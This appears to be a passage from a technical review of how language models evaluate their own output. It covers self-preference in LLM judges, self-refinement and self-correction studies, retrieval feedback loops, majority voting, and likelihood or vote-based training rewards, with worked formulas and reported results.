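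*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* examined this in ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 pre-written sentences. The researchers paired one of a judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had scored about equally without labels. They then told the judge that each was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model".

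On a seven-point scale, the "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label. The selection's true source made a difference of only 0.02 points. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another model's.

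The researchers repeated the experiment with full-length research proposals. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

Differences in the text's predictability can hardly explain these results, since the wording was identical under both labels. In most tests of self-preference, however, nobody tells the judge who wrote the text, so the judge would have to infer this.

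When the judges scored the story selections without labels, the estimated self-preference was 0.18 points, but it fell to zero once the researchers excluded two judges that gave nearly every selection the same scores. The researchers regard this as evidence against familiarity as the cause of self-preference. Each model's selections were distinctive enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, so a judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it.

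However, a model doesn't necessarily select the story elements whose wording it predicts best. Each sentence had the same wording whoever selected it, and the researchers shuffled the order of the sentences. The judge's own selections may therefore have had about the same perplexity as the others. If so, the familiarity hypothesis would also predict no self-preference.

### Changing perplexity while keeping the content

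A researcher could separate the two explanations by changing an answer's perplexity while keeping its content and author the same. One model could write several versions of each answer, some worded more predictably for the judge than others, and people could check that the versions were equally good. If familiarity raises the ratings, the judge should give the more predictable versions higher scores, even when another model wrote them. Recognition would instead make the scores depend on whether the judge identifies the text as its own.

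Panickssery and colleagues propose a related test: paraphrasing a model's text until the model no longer recognises it, then checking whether the preference has weakened. But paraphrasing would probably also make the text less predictable to the model, so both explanations predict a weaker preference. Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which DeepSeek-V3 rewrote answers in a single style, has the same limitation. They used a separate model that represents the meaning of texts to check how much the content had changed, but the rewriting changed both the wording and the author of the judge's answers.

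Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, came closer to the ideal experiment, but they tested retrievers, programs that score how relevant a document is to a search query. Many retrievers tend to rank machine-written documents above human ones with similar content. To see whether perplexity was the reason, Wang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B rewrite human documents at several temperatures. The same model wrote every rewrite and the content was meant to stay the same, but higher temperatures made the wording less predictable. Human reviewers found fewer differences in quality among the rewrites than between the rewrites and the originals.

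As perplexity rose, the relevance scores from a retriever called ANCE fell, with a correlation stronger than −0.8 in all three document collections. This is good evidence that wording can affect a retriever's score when the author stays the same. But the correlations use averages for each temperature, which hide the variation between documents, so the relationship for a single document is probably much weaker. A higher temperature can also introduce odd or inaccurate words, and these might lower the scores, rather than perplexity itself.

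Wang and colleagues then estimated the size of the effect for six retrievers on the same three collections. They used a method called two-stage regression, which predicts each document's perplexity from whether a person or a machine wrote it, then relates the predicted perplexity to the relevance score. With only two possible sources, the estimate reduces to a ratio:

effect = (mean relevance of rewrites − mean relevance of originals) / (mean perplexity of rewrites − mean perplexity of originals)

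In 10 of the 18 combinations, higher perplexity significantly lowered the relevance score. Only one of those 10 came from the collection of scientific papers. The method assumes that machine rewriting affects relevance scores only through perplexity. If rewriting also makes a document clearer or brings its vocabulary closer to the queries, the estimated effect of perplexity would include those benefits. The temperature experiment is therefore better evidence of a causal effect, even though the regression covers more retrievers.

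Wang and colleagues also suggest an explanation for the effect. The retrievers started as language models trained to fill in missing words, and were then trained to match documents with queries. In a simplified mathematical model, adjustments that improve performance on one of these tasks tend to improve it on the other, so a retriever may still rate predictable text higher. Chat models used as judges also start by learning to predict words, so they could have a similar weakness. But their later training is different, and they judge by following instructions, so the size of the effect in retrievers is a poor guide to its size in judges.

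## Self-critique and revision: when a model reviews its own text

In self-refinement, how a model rates its own text determines which version is kept. A lenient review could leave mistakes in a draft or let a worse revision replace it. Tests of self-refinement find that models overrate their own text, and do so more as the rounds go on. But models also make the opposite mistake and find fault with correct answers.

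### One round of self-refinement

In the loop that Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) run in *Pride and Prejudice*, the model writes a draft, y, and lists the errors it finds. A fixed rule turns the list into a score. For translations, each minor error subtracts 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25. The model then uses the draft and the list to write a revision, r, and reviews it in the same way. The program keeps the revision only if it scores higher than the draft.

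Let θ be the true quality of a text and e the amount by which the model overrates it. The program accepts the revision when

[θ(r) − θ(y)] + [e(r) − e(y)] > 0

If a model overrates its draft and its revision equally, the overrating cancels out and the model picks the better version. It accepts a worse revision only if it overrates the revision more than the draft. Equal leniency can still do harm earlier in the loop, because a model that finds no errors in its draft has no reason to revise it.

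This happened when GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about 4-month-old mice that used to be diabetic. Its draft described four rats that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and a human rater scored it −11. GPT-4 then changed a few words and scored the result −10, while the human scored it −12, so a slightly worse translation replaced the draft. After another rewording, GPT-4 found no errors and gave a perfect 0, although the translation still mentioned the rats and the human scored it −11.

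Overrating can grow in this loop even if the model has no preference for its own text. Suppose every version is equally good and the model's scoring errors are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points. The program keeps the version with the highest score, which is the one with the most favourable error. After one revision, the surviving text is overrated by 1.7 points on average, and after ten revisions by 4.8.

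The best-known version of the loop, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), has no such acceptance test. The model gives specific feedback on its draft and rewrites it, with all the earlier drafts and feedback in the prompt. The loop ends after a set number of rounds or when the feedback calls for no more changes, and it normally returns the last draft. Overly lenient feedback therefore ends the loop too early, and a mistaken criticism can spoil a good draft because no test rejects the worse version.

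### Early hopes and later tests

Madaan and colleagues had GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 critique and revise their own output for up to four rounds on seven tasks, and scores rose by about 20 points on average.

| Task | First draft | After self-refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue responses (share preferred) | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Sentences that must include 20 to 30 given words | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making programs faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
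| School mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The dialogue result is the most impressive but probably the least reliable, since Madaan and colleagues relied partly on GPT-4 to judge preferences. They report a 71% correlation between its judgments and human preferences on this task. The word-list result is more reliable because a program can check it. It also suggests that self-critique works when checking a draft is easier than writing it, as comparing a sentence with a list of required words is much easier than fitting them all in at the first attempt.

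In mathematics, finding a mistake can be as hard as avoiding it. ChatGPT solved about 75% of the math problems, but its feedback was "everything looks good" 94% of the time. If both figures cover the same problems, it approved at least three-quarters of its wrong answers. The gain from revision rose to more than 5 points when an outside source told the model which answers were wrong.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) challenged the early optimism about self-correction. According to Song's summary in *Cross-Context Review* (2026), models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and trying sometimes made their answers worse. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2025) similarly concludes from this and later work that successful self-correction often depended on outside information, such as the right answer or the location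 of the error.

A simple calculation shows why revision can easily do more harm than good. If a model answers a share a of questions correctly, fixes a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share c of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

(1 − a)·f − a·c

When 90% of a model's first answers are right, revision raises accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it fixes is more than nine times the share of right answers it spoils.

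*MatSciBench* (2025) found this kind of loss on materials science questions. When five models without extended reasoning reviewed their own answers, they improved 233 and worsened 342, and accuracy fell by 2.1%. The loss was larger on easy questions (2.6%) than on hard ones (1.1%), as one would expect if the models had more right answers to spoil on the easy questions. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the main cause was the model finding a problem that wasn't there.

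Self-preference would make a model criticise its own answers too little, not too much, so it can't explain those losses. It might explain some of the wrong answers that stayed wrong, since the model simply repeated its answer in 56.1% of those cases, but a model that lacked the necessary knowledge would also repeat its answer.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, seem to be somewhat better at revising their own answers, but the evidence from 2025 is mixed. *RefineBench* (2025) had models revise their responses over several turns without help. Most models' scores stayed the same or fell by up to 2.5 points, while some reasoning models gained up to 2.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at only 31.3%. When told what their answers were missing, several models came close to a perfect score within five turns. These models could therefore make most of the necessary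 changes, but did not work out on their own which ones were needed.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 improved consistently over repeated revisions on tests of common sense, mathematics and programming, though with diminishing returns. But *RefineBench* found that most DeepSeek reasoning models got worse. The tasks may explain the difference, because a model can recalculate the one answer to a mathematics problem, while a long response can fall short in many ways.

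Reasoning models can also correct themselves before they give an answer, although *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) concludes that people have overstated this ability. If the first step of the reasoning was wrong, the final answer usually was too. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers planted errors in the reasoning of R1 models as they solved school mathematics problems. The models still gave the right answer without correcting the error in writing in 55% to 78% of cases, and they corrected it in writing in less than 6%. The written critique is therefore an incomplete record of what a model has detected. Planted errors may be easier to recover from than a wrong approach the model chose itself.

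Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the exact rates are out of date. The calculation above still applies, so the more accurate a newer model is, the more selective its criticism has to be.

### Ten rounds of revision

Xu and colleagues measured how overrating changes over repeated rounds. They define bias as the average difference between the score a model gives its own text, ŝᵢ, and the text's true quality, θᵢ:

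bias = (1/n) Σ (ŝᵢ − θᵢ)

An average can hide a lopsided pattern. If a model underrates two texts by 1 point each and overrates a third by 2, its bias is zero. Xu and colleagues therefore add a second measure, distance skewness. If xᵢ = ŝᵢ − θᵢ is the error on text i, then around zero

skewness = 1 − Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / Σ|xᵢ + xⱼ|

where both sums run over all pairs of texts, including each text paired with itself. The measure is 0 when the errors are symmetrical around zero and 1 when they are all the same size in the same direction. The three errors above give 0.25.

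Researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini, Llama 2, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE on translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. Three of the models also solved mathematics problems and wrote sentences that had to include about 30 given words. The models' bias towards their own text increased over the rounds of revision in all three tasks. For Yoruba, a person also scored some of the first drafts and the texts that remained after ten rounds.

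| Model | Human score, before and after | Model's own score, before and after | Reported bias, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0, −15.1 | −6.92, −0.52 | 8.06, 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2, −21.9 | −2.61, −0.03 | 19.6, 21.9 |
| Gemini | −17.3, −18.3 | −8.92, −0.72 | 9.62, 17.6 |

GPT-4's skewness rose from 0.452 to 0.692, so its errors also became more one-sided. Gemini's reported starting bias doesn't match its raw scores, which give about 8.4. If the raw scores are right, its bias rose slightly more than reported.

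After ten rounds, GPT-4 scored its translations as almost perfect, yet they were no better than at the start. This is partly because the program keeps a revision only if the model's own score rises. That score can therefore never fall, and bias must grow unless quality improves just as fast. An experiment with no revision supports this explanation. Xu and colleagues had three models write several translations of each sentence and choose the one they scored highest. Llama 2's bias rose from 8.75 with one translation to 14.1 with four and 19.8 with eight.

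Selection can't explain the bias in the first drafts, because the program had not yet chosen between versions. Self-preference might explain it, but so might poor knowledge of Yoruba. GPT-3.5 translated worst and overrated its drafts most, as one would expect if the gaps in its knowledge that caused the errors also kept it from noticing them.

To check whether models favour their own style, Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to paraphrase 100 translations by another system. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated the originals, but bias rose in all three models once the text was in their own words. This fits the hypothesis that models overrate familiar wording, but the researchers attribute the rise mainly to a fall in quality that the models scored as an improvement. The study doesn't show that likelihood caused the bias, because it never measured the probability the models assigned to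 either version.

The human scores also come from one graduate student, who rated only 50 texts per model at each stage. For the rest of the translation results, the researchers used BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a reference version, and converted its scores to the human scale.

Revision did make the translations more fluent and easier to understand, according to an automatic measure, though this could make errors of meaning harder to notice. In the word-list task, the share of GPT-3.5's sentences that included every word rose from about 2% to 20% by the fifth round, although GPT-3.5's own assessments showed much faster improvement.

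Translations also improved when the feedback came from InstructScore, a separate model that could see the reference translation. The feedback gave the location, type and severity of each error, but not how to fix it. In the Yoruba example, GPT-4 then revised its translation to refer to formerly diabetic mice instead of rats, and the human score rose from −11 to −1 in two revisions. GPT-4 was evidently able to correct the sentence once InstructScore had pointed out the errors.

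### Errors a model corrects only for others

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it doesn't know better, or because it doesn't use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one version, a user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, and the model replies. In the other, the wrong answer is the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. The blind spot is the relative loss of accuracy in the second version:

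blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply / accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

Across 14 open models without extended reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The table gives their average accuracy on trivial questions, on school mathematics with errors planted by GPT-4.1, and on harder mathematics with real errors from other models' solutions.

| Where the error appears | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
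|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's own reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had an average blind spot of 41.4%. On the trivial questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, it corrected 99.7% of the errors in a user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own reply.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. These words contain no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to correct many of the errors.

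Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to train assistants. These mostly show polished answers, and in five common collections at least half the examples contain no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two collections of text from reasoning models, the median example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. A model trained on few replies that change direction will rarely write one. "Wait" may work because it makes a correction the natural way to continue.

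To test this, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. Its blind spot fell by 76.0% on average, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems after it had made an error rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. More than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new facts. Reasoning models, whose training includes many such corrections, had a small or even negative blind spot.

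Changing the model's internal activations can have a similar effect. Tsui calculated the average difference in Llama's activations between the two versions, then shifted the activations towards the version with the user's error. When the error was in Llama's own school mathematics, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size made no difference. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it probably works in another way.

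The likelihood gap probably doesn't cause the blind spot, because the wording was identical in the user's turn and the model's turn, and the model had written neither copy. But the test doesn't isolate authorship. A user's wrong answer gives the model a reason to reply with a correction, whereas once a reply contains an answer, the model may simply end it. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the speaker's role from the position in the conversation, and limits the claim to roles.

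The effect also looks much smaller for mistakes that models make naturally. Tsui took errors that three small models had left uncorrected in their own answers and presented them as a user's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. These figures are a lower bound on the errors the models could have caught, since a model might miss an error in a user's message even when it is able to correct it. Still, they suggest that tests with planted errors greatly exaggerate how often presenting an error as a user's would help.

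Models also vary widely around the 64.5% average. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found some self-correction in every model it tested, including those without special training for it. On one mathematics benchmark, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B recovered from planted errors about as well as the reasoning model QwQ. Qwen also did well in Tsui's study, where it had the highest accuracy of the 14 models after an error in its own school mathematics, at 58%. Mistral Small had the lowest, at 1.1%.

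Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state and multiply together the matrices that describe how each step of writing changes it. The spectral radius of the product, ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue, and determines whether repeated applications make a disturbance grow or die out. They claim that a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, and that a word such as "Wait" works if its relative effect on the internal state exceeds

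(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The formula fails where it is most needed. For Qwen2.5-7B, Petrova and Vejsiu estimate that ρ is 1.22, which gives a threshold of about −0.10, so even a word with no effect would pass. They acknowledge that the threshold is uninformative when ρ is 1 or more. They illustrate the effect of "Wait" with a ρ of 0.95, but their theory predicts no blind spot at that value.

The reported figures are also inconsistent. Petrova and Vejsiu report an average blind spot of 64.5% across four language models, but the figures for the individual models are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average about 36%. The training-data explanation has much better support.

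### Review in a fresh session

If a model overlooks errors because they appear in its own reply, moving the text to a new conversation should help. Song tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, using 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts with five planted errors in each. Song reported F1 scores, which account for both missed errors and false alarms.

| Review | What the reviewer could see | F1 |
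|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Only the text | 28.6% |
| Same session, once | The whole conversation | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The text and the original request | 23.8% |
| Same session, twice | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.7% |

A fresh review did significantly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but not significantly better than a single review (p = 0.26). The difference from the single review was significant in an earlier version of the paper, before Song excluded one of the three single-review runs because its records could not be verified.

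Given the blind spot, we would expect a fresh session to help more than Song found. The benefit may have been smaller partly because Song explicitly asked for a review in every condition. This might work much like "Wait", because it makes looking for errors the natural next step.

Even the comparison with the second review is uncertain, because the reviews in the original session were in Korean and the fresh ones in English, and the program that matched them to the planted errors compared them partly with Korean descriptions. A fresh session changes only the context given to the same model, whereas a reviewer from another model family might find different errors.

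### When a model's answers return through search

A model can also read its own text long after the conversation has ended. Many assistants search the web and base their answers on the pages they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If someone publishes an assistant's answer as an article, the assistant may later use that article as a source.

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used 1,019 questions, such as which Twitch streamers are the best. In each round, a model answered the question ten times from a set of sources, then expanded one or more of its answers into articles, which became possible sources for the next round. In some simulations, the articles replaced the existing sources, all at once or one per round. In others, they were added to a growing collection, and a search program selected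 which passages the model saw.

Of the 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in what Druck and Smith call collapse. For questions that compare products, people or places, this means that all ten answers named the same ones. For other questions, it means that every pair of answers they checked said essentially the same thing. A few simulations met this definition from the start, usually under 10% of those for comparison questions. Collapse did not occur unless the researchers added articles by the model.

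The surviving answers were not always the ones the original sources favoured. In one simulation, half of the first answers named a particular streamer, and by the fifth round all of them did, while others who had been named often were gone. Repeating the simulation produced different survivors. Chance therefore strongly influences the outcome, because the article that enters the collection may be based on just one of the ten answers.

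Replacing a single original source with one of the model's articles was enough to collapse 22.8% of the comparison questions. Replacing every source at once raised this only to 28.7%. At that stage the models cited their own articles 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other machine-written sources and 7.4% for human-written ones.

Druck and Smith tested whether models cited their own articles more often because those articles were better. They had GPT-5.2 score every source on eight qualities, including accuracy, relevance and how directly it answered the question. Among sources with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, models still cited their own articles 38.2% of the time and the original sources 13.3%. After controlling for all eight scores, a source's citation rate was 26 percentage points higher if the citing model had written it, but being machine-written did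 not in itself raise the rate.

These controls make a general preference for machine text unlikely, but they don't establish self-preference. Each article started as an answer to the same question, based on all the original sources, so it combines what the others contain separately. A summary by another model might attract just as many citations, but Druck and Smith have not tested this. They also say they can't tell whether style or content makes the difference, and they did not measure likelihood.

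Both researchers work at Graphite Growth, which has its own tool for tracking prompts and so may have a commercial interest in how assistants choose their sources. Their simulations show only what could happen on the web. An AI detector classified 42.7% of the sources that ChatGPT cited for their questions in June 2026 as at least partly machine-written, but its results don't show which of those sources came from ChatGPT's own answers. The simulations also leave out new articles by other writers, which would compete with the model's own articles in the search results.

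## Agreement and confidence, as a check on answers and as a training reward

In Druck and Smith's retrieval simulations, complete agreement among a model's ten answers counted as collapse, but in self-consistency it counts as evidence that an answer is right. Both readings can be correct, because agreement shows only that the model gives one answer most of its probability. Relying on agreement helps when that answer is right and does harm when it is wrong, and training a model to agree with itself strengthens both effects.

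How well agreement and confidence work depends on whether the model gives its right answers a higher probability than its wrong ones. The likelihood gap between a model's text and human text plays no direct part, because the model wrote all the candidate answers.

### What a vote estimates

In self-consistency, the most frequent of N sampled answers wins, and an answer's share of the votes estimates its total probability over all the lines of reasoning that lead to it:

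P(a | x) = Σ P(y | x), over every solution y to question x that ends in answer a

There are far too many possible solutions to compute this sum directly, but a few dozen samples give a usable estimate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports the best-known result, in which voting over 40 solutions raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%.

A right answer can win with well under half the votes if the wrong ones are scattered. Suppose the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and seven different wrong answers 10% of the time each. A vote of 40 samples will then be right more than 80% of the time. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves a general guarantee. If there are M possible answers and the most probable one leads the next by γ, a vote of N samples returns the most probable answer with a probability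 of at least

1 − (M − 1)·e^(−Nγ²/2)

In this example γ is 0.2, and 200 samples guarantee at least 87%, though far fewer would usually be enough.

However, the formula concerns the most probable answer, whether or not it is right. If a question has only two possible answers and the model gets it right 40% of the time, a vote of 41 samples is right only when at least 21 of them are:

Σ C(41, k)·0.4ᵏ·0.6⁴¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 21 to 41, which is about 0.10

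On this question, a single sample is right 40% of the time, a vote over five samples 32% of the time, and a vote over 41 samples about 10% of the time. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, as the number of samples grows, the chance of the right answer beating a given wrong one tends to 1 if the model gives the right answer a higher probability, and to 0 if it gives it a lower one. The guide's claim that accuracy always improves with more samples is therefore false for questions like this one.

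### When voting makes answers worse

Such questions can be common when a model is weak at the task. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers from each of two small models to each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Compared with a single answer, voting lowered the chance of being right on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

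The average rose because the gains, though fewer than the losses, were larger. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and a wrong one more often, voting can lower its accuracy on that question by at most 20 points. If the right answer is the most common at 40%, voting can raise accuracy by as much as 60 points. The average can therefore improve slightly even when accuracy falls on most questions.

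Stronger models get fewer majority votes wrong, but more sampling doesn't correct many of the errors that remain. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested three open reasoning models on 150 recent contest mathematics questions. A majority vote among 16 solutions was right 78.4% of the time. In 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong, at least one of the 16 solutions had the right answer. In the other 57%, none did, so no method of choosing among the samples could have found it.

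Ma and Zhang then had the same model produce eight more solutions, and replaced the original answer only if at least five agreed on a different one. This rarely changed an answer, and never did when they required seven to agree. That is unsurprising, because new samples from the same model estimate the same most probable answer.

Running code helped more. The model wrote eight programs to solve each question, and the researchers ran them. Requiring six programs to agree corrected 2.6 of every 100 votes and spoiled none, while requiring only five corrected 2.8 but spoiled 0.7. Running a program means the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself, but it can still misread the question when it writes the code. The experiment also doesn't prove that running the code caused the improvement. A more accurate second model also corrected some votes, but the combination never clearly beat the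 second model alone.

### Choosing the most probable of 50 samples

Voting needs short answers that a program can compare, but best-of-N sampling works for any text. A program samples N responses from the model, scores them and keeps the best. The score can be the log-likelihood that the model itself assigns to each response.

Sampling many solutions and keeping the most likely one might beat greedy decoding, which considers one step at a time and can miss the most probable solution. Suppose a model starts a solution with method A 60% of the time and method B 40% of the time. After A, it has ten equally likely ways to continue, and after B only one. Each complete A solution has a probability of 0.06, while the B solution has a probability of 0.40. Greedy decoding starts with A, so it misses the B solution. Among 50 random samples, the B solution will almost certainly appear, and it will have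 the highest likelihood.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, suggest that a model can improve without outside information because scoring a given response is easy, while finding the most probable one can be computationally intractable. They use "sharpening" to mean any process that shifts a model towards responses it scores highly.

To test the idea, the researchers gave seven models up to 256 questions from each of six tasks, covering mathematics, logic and college science. Each model generated 50 responses per question at temperature 1, and they kept the one with the highest total log-likelihood. For every model and task, the selected responses did better than a single random sample. The results were mixed against greedy decoding, but every model improved on at least one task, and every task had at least one model that improved. Most of the gain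 came from the first 10 or 20 samples.

Drawing more samples sometimes lowered accuracy. The researchers attribute the drop with Llama-3.2-3B to a weak model whose likelihoods were a poor guide. With GPT-3.5 on school mathematics, the method favoured short responses, which tend to have a higher total log-likelihood but here left out reasoning the model needed. Dividing the log-likelihood by response length and majority voting both generally gave larger gains.

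These results are consistent with the earlier evidence that the most probable text is often dull, repetitive or empty. Best-of-50 chooses among ordinary random samples, which are very unlikely to include the most probable text. The tasks also have right answers, so a predictable response can be a good one, which is less often true of a story.

### Own likelihood as a reward

Generating 50 responses every time is expensive, so a developer might train the model to produce the high-likelihood responses directly. One way is reinforcement learning with the log-likelihood as the reward. Developers usually add a penalty, weighted by β, for moving too far from the original model. If p is the original model's distribution over complete responses and π the trained model's, training maximises

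J(π) = Σ π(y) log p(y) − β·D(π‖p)

Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

J(π) = Σ π(y)·[(1 + β) log p(y) − β log π(y)]

Now let Z be the sum of p(y)^(1+1/β) over all responses. The same expression becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β·D(π ‖ p^(1+1/β)/Z)

Only the last term depends on π, and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions match. The best possible trained model is therefore

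π*(y) = p(y)^(1+1/β) / Z

With β = 1, training squares each response's probability and rescales the results so they add up to 1. In the example with methods A and B, squaring gives 0.16 for the B solution and 0.0036 for each of the ten A solutions, or 0.036 in total. After rescaling, B rises from 40% to 82%. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and an exponent above 2, and as β approaches zero, all the probability moves to B.

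Lowering the temperature would do the opposite. A temperature of 0.5 also squares probabilities, but separately at each step, so A would rise from 60% to 69%. Voting could also favour A, because if all ten A solutions end in the same answer, that answer gets 60% of the votes, even though each A solution is much less probable than B. Training that rewards likelihood can therefore favour a different answer from training that rewards agreement, even with the same model.

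Huang and colleagues tried a simpler form of training. They generated 50 responses to each question, kept the most probable one and trained the model to predict it. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by a relative 19% on contest mathematics, 12% on logic and 2% on school mathematics, compared with greedy decoding by the original model. Mistral-7B gained about 9% on contest mathematics, though its results varied a lot between runs. These gains are probably near the most the method can achieve, because the researchers chose combinations of model and task where best-of-50 had already worked well and reported the best version of the model from each training run.

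Researchers disagree about how much a model gains from matching the sharpened distribution itself. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports that sampling from it, with no training, worked about as well as reinforcement learning. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss found in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) that such samplers don't reach that distribution with a realistic amount of computation, and mostly search for high-likelihood text. They instead trained models towards p⁴ (β = 1/3) and tested them on 500 contest mathematics problems.

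| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained | Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | Phi-3.5-mini, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0% | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Best of several samples, by total log-likelihood | 62.6% | 75.9% | 43.8% |
| Best of several samples, by average log-likelihood | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
| Training towards p⁴ | Failed | 78.4% | 43.6% |

Training helped the tuned Qwen model most, and also raised its accuracy on GPQA Diamond to 41.0%, from 35.1% at low temperature. It did little for Phi. It made the pretrained Qwen model produce uselessly short responses, which p⁴ strongly favours. Choosing among a few samples avoided this problem because it never got near the true optimum. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports a better result for training. The trained model gained 11.6 points with one response, while the untrained model gained 12.4 points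 from 16 candidates.

### Majority vote as a reward

The same derivation works for any reward r. The best trained model is

π*(y) = p(y)·e^(r(y)/β) / Z

For a majority-vote reward, r is 1 if a response ends in the most common answer and 0 otherwise. Training then multiplies the probability of every majority response by e^(1/β) and rescales. If the majority answer starts with a total probability of m, it ends with

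m′ = m·e^(1/β) / (m·e^(1/β) + 1 − m)

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 45% of the time, the right answer 35% and other answers 20%. With β = 1, training multiplies 0.45 by 2.718 to give 1.223, so the three values now add up to 1.773. Dividing by this total gives 0.69 for the wrong answer and 0.20 for the right one. Repeating the calculation from each new starting point gives the following.

| Round | Wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
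|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The average reward rises from 0.45 to 0.94 while accuracy falls from 35% to 4%. If the right answer had started with 45% instead, accuracy would have risen to 94%. The reward would be the same in both cases, so someone who doesn't know the right answer can't tell from it whether accuracy is rising or falling.

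The calculation is simplified. A real update moves the model only part of the way to the optimum, and with few samples the right answer might win an early vote by chance. The calculation also measures the penalty in each round from the newly trained model. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, the wrong answer's probability would stop rising at 0.69.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove that the repeated process converges to the first majority answer if that answer stays the majority and every update makes it more probable. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which are usually based on known answers.) They show that other rewards based on a model's confidence have a similar sharpening effect. Huang and colleagues note that their framework also covers rewards based on a model's judgments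 of its own answers, which developers use in alignment training.

### Early gains, then collapse

He and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model, using DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. One version learned from majority votes and another from the true answers. They scored both versions on three sets of contest problems, averaging over 32 solutions to each problem.

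At first, the model trained on majority votes did as well as the one trained on true answers, or slightly better. Then its accuracy fell while its majority-vote reward kept rising. The researchers varied the temperature, the number of samples, the size of each update batch and the strength of the KL penalty. Some choices greatly delayed the decline, but it eventually happened under nearly every setting. Even when they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data.

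They also compared five rewards and found that each failed in a way that matches its formula.

| Reward | What earns a high score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high total probability | Very short responses |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |
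| Token-level entropy | Low entropy at each token | Repetitive text |

Despite its name, the trajectory-level entropy reward is given for low perplexity. A model can earn it by repeating itself in loops like those Holtzman and colleagues saw in GPT-2 with greedy decoding and beam search. A user can avoid loops caused by a decoding method by switching to another one, but training on this reward makes looping part of the model's ordinary behaviour.

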